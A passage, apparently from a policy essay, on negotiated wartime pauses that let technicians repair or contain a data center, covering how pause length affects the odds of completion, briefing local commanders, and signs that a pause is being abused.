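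The more days a repair takes, the more likely the pause is to collapse before the work is done. Suppose a repair takes 40 hours and a crew spends one hour of each nine-hour pause on the road, so it needs five days. If there is a 10% chance each day that the pause will collapse, the chance that it holds for all five days is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Two crews could finish in three days, which raises the chance to about 73%. Storing spare parts near important sites before a war would also shorten repairs, and would avoid a slow start like Sudan's.

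Local commanders have to know the terms, as they did in El Salvador. Before the technicians set out, each side should therefore confirm that its units near the route have received the order.

A pause is being abused if military trucks appear on the protected road, if the host removes computers from the building before the technicians arrive, or if one side repeatedly attacks nearby as soon as a pause ends. A protected area that shrinks from one pause to the next, as it did in northern Gaza, is also a bad sign. The vaccination campaign there could wait ten days for new terms, but a containment could not, so the host's own staff should be able to keep the data center off and its cables disconnected without outside help.
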